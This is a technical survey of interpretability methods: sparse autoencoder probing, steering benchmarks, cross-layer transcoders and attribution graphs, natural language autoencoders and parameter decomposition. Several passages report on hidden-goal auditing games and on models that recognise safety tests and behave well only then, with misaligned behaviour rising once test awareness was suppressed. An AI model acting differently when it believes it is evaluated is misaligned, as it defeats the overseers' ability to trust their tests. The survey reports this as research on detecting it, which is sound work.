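Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best score on validation data and only then measured its score on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, and the difference in test scores is what access to SAEs adds.

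| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
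| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changed language, names or style | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data are misleading, so the comparison was directly between one SAE probe and logistic regression.

One of the shifted tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", does not mention this limitation.

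These findings seemed to contradict an earlier Anthropic report from October 2024, which found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. The Anthropic team took each latent's maximum over all tokens in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the maximum, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. A fairer comparison includes an ordinary probe that learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to detect the property from the weighted tokens. With this probe included, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

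They also compared eight SAE designs, from the 2023 ReLU autoencoder to Matryoshka. Newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the large improvements in reconstruction during 2024 brought little or no measurable gain on this task. L0 mattered more than the design. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, which fits the argument that most open dictionaries are too sparse.

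### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. GPT-4o mini wrote the labelled examples, and the 144 training examples for each concept cost less than one cent in total.

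The steering test added a concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

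The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
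| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. It needs no training, yet it beat SAE latents on both tests.

The detection results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Choosing each latent with labelled examples, instead of by its automatic description, raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from wrong or vague descriptions. The task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions favour concepts tied to single tokens and that SAEs might do better with improved descriptions.

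Better descriptions would not obviously fix steering, because the latents chosen with labels steered no better than the others. Linear probes, among the best detectors, steered even worse than SAE latents. Steering with a direction that detects a concept evidently does not always make the model write about it.

### Attempts to close the steering gap

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, build on this difference between reading and writing. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly push the model towards certain words, and few do both strongly. Arad and colleagues look for the second kind. They use the model's output layer to find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent and check how probable the most likely of those tokens becomes.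 This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. High-scoring latents are mostly in the last third of the model.

They tested the idea on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
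| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but part of it came before any filtering, presumably because they steered differently. Filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. The filter therefore helps someone who can choose which latents to steer with, but not someone who needs a particular concept whose latent fails the test.

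Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched Gemma Scope latents to tags by checking how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though it stayed below prompting. The concepts differed from AxBench's and were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. The method also needs labelled data, so it loses some of the SAE's advantage over supervised methods.

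Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see its value in research, where it can confirm that a latent has the effect its label implies. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Other latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept work about as well, so including the fragments of a split feature may help.

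### Finding what nobody was looking for

All three comparisons start from a known concept, which favors methods that learn from labels. Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. An SAE needs no labels and produces a long list of candidate concepts, so its supporters expect it to be most useful for finding new ones.

In the harmful-intent test, for example, Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated the two training sets and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any probe, so the linear probe's near-perfect score partly depends on a cleaning step that SAEs made easier. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone.

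Kantamneni and colleagues had similar results but found that simpler methods could match them. One latent separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but fired mainly on full stops. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation and would have led to the same conclusion.

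The other dataset, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, had many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them. Both a latent and logistic regression helped identify the mislabeled sentences, but the latent classified them correctly much more often. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences. Its advantage on mislabeled sentences is still useful for finding errors in a dataset.

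SAEs have some practical advantages in this kind of work. Neuronpedia already has descriptions for many latents, and an SAE can show several independent patterns in a dataset where a probe gives only one direction. SAEs can also help generate hypotheses about how two sets of texts differ. A researcher can list the latents that fire more often in one set and read their descriptions as possible explanations. Smith and colleagues mention such work as a promising sign. They also point out that the autoencoder need not belong to the model under study, since the question is about the texts.

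In controlled comparisons, SAEs have rarely beaten simpler methods, and only on narrow tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns, and this worked better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard this as a niche case involving a concept that is probably easy for SAEs to capture. Another study found SAE classifiers better at detecting personal information, except when all the data were in English.

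### Hidden goals and pre-release audits

The best-known test of discovery was an auditing game. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it without being told what it was. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late November 2025), Google DeepMind's team counts the extraction of this goal among the successes of SAEs. But the team notes that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts that this would work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal by accident. The game therefore shows that SAEs can help an investigator, but it gives little idea of how much they add to a good search tool.

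The same document lists the discovery, made with SAE latents, that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. The team found this persuasive because the search did not involve refusals to answer, yet the latents it found affected whether the model said "I don't know".

Laboratories have also used interpretability before releasing a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team thinks it possible but unlikely that the direction itself carried some misalignment.

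This assessment is a success for interpretability but weak evidence for SAEs. Lindsey's team explores models with latents, probes and steering together, and its audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 used this combination. SAEs did not beat a simple steering vector at the crucial step. Nanda (2025) used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, to argue that researchers should test their methods on concrete tasks.

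### Stepping back, then releasing a larger suite

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that Google DeepMind's team would give less priority to fundamental SAE research. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, which no longer seemed likely to transform interpretability. They still planned to use SAEs as one tool among several, mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour, and recommended that other researchers work on known faults such as absorption rather than small gains in reconstruction.

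Nine months later, the team released Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". The release is compatible with that decision, because applying a known recipe to new models is different from searching for a better one. The March report had already tested two parts of the Gemma Scope 2 recipe. It found that continuing to train a base model's SAEs on chat data worked as well as training new ones from scratch, and that a penalty on frequent latents removed most of them while making reconstruction only slightly worse. Most of the remaining work was computation, which few outside groups could afford.

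Google DeepMind (2025) also wants outside researchers to use the suite to audit AI agents and to work on jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. These are mostly exploratory uses, where the team still expects SAEs to help. Even so, the team had called SAEs overfunded before making this large investment in them.

### Pragmatists and their critics

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the move away from SAEs to reverse-engineering neural networks in general. Nanda's team now starts with a concrete goal for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable task as a proxy for it. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, which the paper calls "method minimalism". Under this approach, a new or complicated method is worth developing only once the simple ones have failed.

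The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, the measure on which the laboratories' designs had converged, and now considers this a tactical mistake. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for SAEs to become useful, so progress on this measure did not show whether they were. The team says it learned far more from the failed probing experiments.

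Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's TopK paper, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. He still wants to understand fully how networks work, because that makes it much easier to find out what has gone wrong in a model. He cites simpler and more faithful circuits as evidence of progress, including his own team's work on models with sparse connections. He is defending the aim of full understanding, not SAEs in particular. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both men, credits pragmatists like Nanda with testing ideas against real behaviour but argues that each side misses something.

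Some readers thought the pragmatic statement gave up too much. One commented that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and could not have been planned by asking what they would be good for. But a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and said the outcome had been foreseeable. Another reader quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win their status by solving problems that practitioners regard as acute. By that standard, better reconstruction could never have made the SAE a paradigm, because reconstruction was not the problem anyone ultimately wanted to solve.

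*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that do not, so if both compete on the same practical score, researchers will keep only the internal methods that raise the score, whether or not they produce understanding. This fairly describes the three comparisons from early 2025, none of which measured understanding. But Nanda's team also accepts tasks that do measure it. The team counts the hidden-goal game as one and says it is still excited about SAE research aimed at such audits.

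## Why did Anthropic move from residual-stream autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders?

In March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team scaled back its work on SAEs, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model computes an answer. The method still used sparse latents, but trained them to imitate the model's computation rather than reconstruct its activations.

Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet identified concepts active at one layer in the middle of the model. They couldn't show how the model had arrived at those concepts or what it did with them next. Training an SAE at every layer would not have solved this. If a latent for Texas is active at layer 5 and a latent for Austin at layer 6, the effect of the first on the second depends on what else is active, because each neuron in the MLP between them responds to the whole activation at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen,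 Lindsey et al., 2025) calls SAEs "suboptimal" for studying circuits for this reason.

SAEs at every layer would also find the same concept many times. The residual stream carries information forward, and its norm tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a feature that later layers need. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from single-layer SAEs to initialise a multi-layer model, their first method kept picking latents at different layers that represented more or less the same concept.

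### Transcoders, crosscoders and their combination

Transcoders, which Google's Gemma Scope suites also include, predict an MLP's output y from the residual stream x just before it:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

When a transcoder replaces the MLP, a latent's direct effect on a later latent is its value times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction, whatever else is active. For example, if the value is 3 and the dot product is 0.2, the latent adds 0.6 to the later latent's input.

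A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, to its output ŷ. This term approximates the part of the MLP that behaves linearly, so the latents can model the rest.

Anthropic introduced crosscoders in October 2024. A single crosscoder latent can represent a concept across several layers, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate copy of it for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines this with the transcoder's target, which is the MLP output.

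| Tool | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activation at one place | The same activation |
| Transcoder | Residual stream before one MLP | That MLP's output |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations |
| CLT | Residual stream before every MLP | Every MLP's output |

Each CLT latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the latents' values and the reconstruction are

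a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,(k→ℓ) a_k

The output of the third MLP, for example, is the sum of contributions from latents at layers 1, 2 and 3. The loss adds up the squared errors at all layers and a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ a_i)

Here i runs over all the latents, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of latent i's decoder directions, and c is a constant. For cross-layer transcoders, Anthropic kept the JumpReLU and the tanh penalty from its January 2025 recipe for SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues found this combination modestly better than the alternatives they tried but suspected that other combinations would do about as well.

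### What Anthropic trained

Anthropic trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. The smallest CLT had 300,000 latents, and the table describes the largest.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
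| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have many decoder directions. The research model's CLT covers 17 layers, so a latent has nine decoder directions on average, while an ordinary transcoder latent has one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

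Anthropic tested how much of the research model's computation the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) captured by replacing all of the model's MLPs with it. The original and the replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. The test is also demanding because errors from earlier replaced layers carry into later ones. Even so, with 50% agreement on these prompts, the CLT is far from a full account of the model.

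### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version of the replacement for a single prompt and use it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how active latents influence one another and the output.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and replace each MLP with the CLT's reconstruction.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values from the original run. They do the same with the numbers by which the model rescales its activations before each layer.
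3. They add an error node for each layer and token. It supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction, so the final prediction now matches the original exactly.
4. They compute the direct effect of each node on each later one. For a latent s with value a_s and a later latent t, the effect is

   A_(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

   where d_(s,ℓ) is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the encoder direction of t, and J_ℓ collects all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects arriving at t add up to its input before the JumpReLU.
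5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

The error nodes guarantee the exact match after step 3, so the match isn't evidence that the CLT is right. If the CLT is poor, error nodes have a lot of influence in the graph.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every effect and rescale the effects arriving at each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

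B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a Texas latent and 0.4 directly from the token "Dallas", while the Texas latent gets 0.7 from "Dallas" and 0.3 from an error node. The total influence of "Dallas" on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the error node's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from tokens, here 0.82. A second measure, completeness, gives more credit to partial explanations.

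Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Many graphs are still too complicated to read after pruning, so researchers group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

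### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first.

The graph suggests that it did both. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital. Both groups feed latents that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut to the answer runs alongside these steps.

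Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by clamping groups of latents to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming group made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".

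The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not be expected to produce California's capital. It doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut.

Another experiment gave less consistent results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 6" latents made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" latents should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

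### How much do the interventions prove?

Some of these tests are bound to succeed because the method holds MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer and keeps attention frozen. Within that range, the direct effect of one latent on another has to agree with the graph. The real tests are the indirect effects further along a chain and the changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also often push latents far beyond zero to get a visible effect, and typically report the layer range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues, however, fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the results.

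In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in each graph, one at a time, and compared the change in later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, which supports using the graphs to choose experiments. But when they perturbed both the original model and its corrected replacement, the responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and diverged over the following layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

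Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Are CLTs better than single-layer transcoders?

The alternative to a CLT is a separate transcoder for each MLP. With 10 million latents in either case on the research model, the CLT's graphs were shorter and more complete. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT replaced with latents at layer 1. For another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the single-layer transcoders, while completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). Ameisen and colleagues also found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better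 on some measures and about equally well on others.

CLTs also did better in Google's comparison, where they needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Adding skip connections improved both kinds. McDougall and colleagues released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, probably because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

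This agreement between two laboratories is useful but limited, because Google used Anthropic's measure of influence, and a tool that merges repeated steps is likely to score well on it. The measure doesn't show whether the model itself takes the shorter route. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model works this way, the CLT's simpler graph leaves out this interaction.

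### Criticisms and replies

Ameisen and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. The most serious is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. If "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", a model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a latent for text that follows "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

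They reply that attention can be broken down too. An attention score multiplies something read from one token by something read from another, so it splits into a sum over pairs of latents, one from each token. The drawback is that if each token has 100 active latents, a single pair of tokens gives 10,000 pairs of latents. They consider finding a good way to handle this one of the most important directions for future work, and suggest that sparse replacements for attention layers might help.

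Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also leave reconstruction error. When a user asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of this to dictionaries that are too small, and note that such an odd prompt is unlike the CLT's training data. Their other results suggest that a graph can be informative despite some error nodes.

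A CLT could also reach the right output by a different method from the model's, so even one with no error on its training data might fail on other inputs. To guard against this, Ameisen and colleagues train on varied text and require the CLT to match every MLP, not only the final answer, but they concede that this gives no guarantee and that they have to check each mechanism afterwards. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a more basic problem. A transcoder is a different kind of function from the network it imitates, they say, so its account is hard to connect to the weights that do the computing. They propose splitting up the weights instead, and report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than CLTs achieve on a small language model.

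Each graph describes only one prompt. In principle, the CLT's weights could give a general map, since the product of one latent's decoder directions and another's encoder direction is the same on every input. But millions of latents share the residual stream, and many pairs that never fire together have large weights between them by accident. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections seemed unrelated to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore reweighted each connection V from latent i to latent j by how the two fire together:

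V′ = V · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

This removed many of the unrelated connections, but it works poorly for latents that suppress one another, since these seldom fire together. The general map worked best on two-digit addition, where the researchers could restrict it to the latents that fire on those problems.

CLTs also share some faults with SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all twelve. Latents also became more specific as the CLT grew, the same feature splitting that researchers had seen in wide SAEs. Grouping latents by hand works around the problem, but it takes time and depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues suggest hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka SAEs as a lasting solution. Training latents to reproduce computation instead of activations made them easier to connect, but didn't settle which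 latents are the right ones.

### Reading activations as text

In May 2025, Anthropic released its graph-building code for open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the project to participants in its fellowship programme, working with Decode Research. But two of Anthropic's main interpretability results from 2026 use neither cross-layer transcoders nor a learned sparse dictionary.

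The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, replaces the list of latents with a written description. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains that one module turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic trains both with reinforcement learning to make the reconstructed activation match the original. The aim is still reconstruction, as in an SAE, but people can read the text directly, without first having to label latents.

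Anthropic tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In a test where the model could have blackmailed an engineer, it refused and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately mistrained model. Agents using natural language autoencoders found the cause in 12% of runs without seeing the training data, while agents with SAE tools or conversation alone almost never did.

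A success rate of 12% is low, and the descriptions aren't reliable in detail. According to The Decoder, they got general topics right about 64% of the time but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Like an SAE, the method is trained to reconstruct, and a fluent description can help with that even if it's false. The method is also expensive and reads only one layer at a time. Anthropic still plans to make it a standard part of its audits before release.

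### The Jacobian lens

The other result came in July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no training of latents. For a layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the residual stream h_ℓ at one token would change the final layer at that token and all later ones, then averages over a thousand prompts:

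J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. This labels every direction, avoiding the unreliable labels that weakened SAEs in AxBench. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither appeared in the text. Like the Texas step in the earlier graph, "nine" is an unwritten intermediate result.

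They also describe activations as sparse combinations of these directions, usually with no more than 25 at a time. These combinations have the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but they never explain more than 10% of an activation's variance, whereas the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65%. This small part still strongly affects what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category and name it, then swapped the representation of that item for another. When they swapped only the part within these combinations, a median of 6 to 7% of a concept's variance, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

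This is partly because they chose the directions with the lens, which picks out whatever affects the model's words. But it is still another case in which variance explained is a poor guide to importance. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

### Are SAEs and CLTs still in use at Anthropic?

Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its agents had SAE tools in the 2026 auditing benchmark, though the tools did badly, and Gurnee and colleagues apply their decomposition to SAE directions as well as to activations. Anthropic had not abandoned SAEs during its March 2025 work on CLTs either, since Ameisen and colleagues thank a colleague for training SAEs on the model used in their study of hidden goals.

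The position of CLTs is less clear. Outsiders can still use them through the open code and Google's Gemma Scope 2, but natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens both work without a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that better methods than CLTs would probably follow, and that researchers could keep the rest of the graph-building procedure and use different components.

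## Can a model's own parameters or neurons replace the learned dictionary?

Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders differ in form from the model itself, an objection that also applies to SAEs and CLTs because all three are extra networks. They see two practical problems with this. A researcher who finds the latent behind some unwanted behaviour still doesn't know which weights to change. It is also hard to predict whether an explanation based on latents will hold for text unlike the text the researcher studied.

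In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried two ways to do without the learned dictionary. One, parameter decomposition, splits the model's own weights into parts. The other goes back to neurons, which much of the field had given up on by 2023. Much of the recent work on both comes from Goodfire, an American interpretability company.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition treats all the weights of a model as one long vector θ and looks for a set of vectors that add up to it:

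θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

Models do not seem to use all their weights on every input. If a weight matrix reads a direction that is absent from the current activation, the part of the matrix that reads it has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs as few parts as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
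- Each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Because the parts must add up to the model's actual weights, they are less able than a transcoder to produce the right output by a method the model doesn't use. The parts must also be simple. Without that requirement, the whole model taken as a single part would be a trivial solution, since it meets the other three requirements.

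Dan Braun and colleagues published the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, then trains the sum of the k most important parts to reproduce the model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three faults of APD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every part takes as much memory as the whole model. The user has to choose k in advance, and on toy models APD found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to what a part contributes.

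Their own version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), came out in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, from the incoming activation and writes one direction, u_c. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to store. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

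SPD also drops k and the gradient estimates. A small network looks at how strongly the activation lines up with v_c and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g_c, from 0 (the input doesn't need it) to 1 (it does). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number m_c:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn evenly between 0 and 1

Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. The loss penalises any change these multipliers cause in the model's output, once with all layers masked together and once with one layer masked at a time, which gives less noisy gradients. It also penalises high importance values, because otherwise the small network could predict 1 for everything and nothing would be removed. A further term makes the subcomponents add up to the model's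 weights.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Braun and colleagues had tested APD on, and in two harder ones that APD could not handle in practice. Nobody had yet applied either method to a full language model.

### Two parts that cancel each other

Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of the unneeded parts be removable. Removing all of them at once would be an easier test, but they reject it because two parts can cancel each other out.

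Suppose that, on one input, part A adds 5 to the score of some word and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both count as unneeded under the easier test. Removing only A lowers the score by 5 and removing only B raises it by 5, so both count as needed under the strict requirement.

The difference matters when combining explanations of several inputs. Suppose that on another input the model's output depends on A but not on B. Under the easier test, the explanation of the first input lists neither part, and the explanation of the second lists only A. A model built from the two lists combined would contain A without B and get the first input wrong by 5 points. Explanations of single inputs therefore have to include parts that cancel if they are to add up to an explanation of the model.

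SPD's random multipliers rarely expose this kind of cancellation when many small parts are involved. If half of 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to a score and the other half each subtract 0.1, random multipliers typically shift the total by about 0.3, but removing only the positive ones shifts it by 5. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in Bushnaq and colleagues' April 2026 report, therefore uses gradient ascent to search for the multipliers that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

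### The five terms of the VPD loss

The VPD loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most damaging multipliers that the search finds | Any combination of unneeded parts is removable |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random multipliers | The same |
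| Importance minimality | High importance values | Few parts per input |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many inputs need | Simplicity |
| Delta penalty | The gap between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Parts add up to the weights |

VPD keeps the gap in the last row as an extra part, Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ, so the parts always sum exactly to W. Δ's importance is defined as 0, so the model has to work without it.

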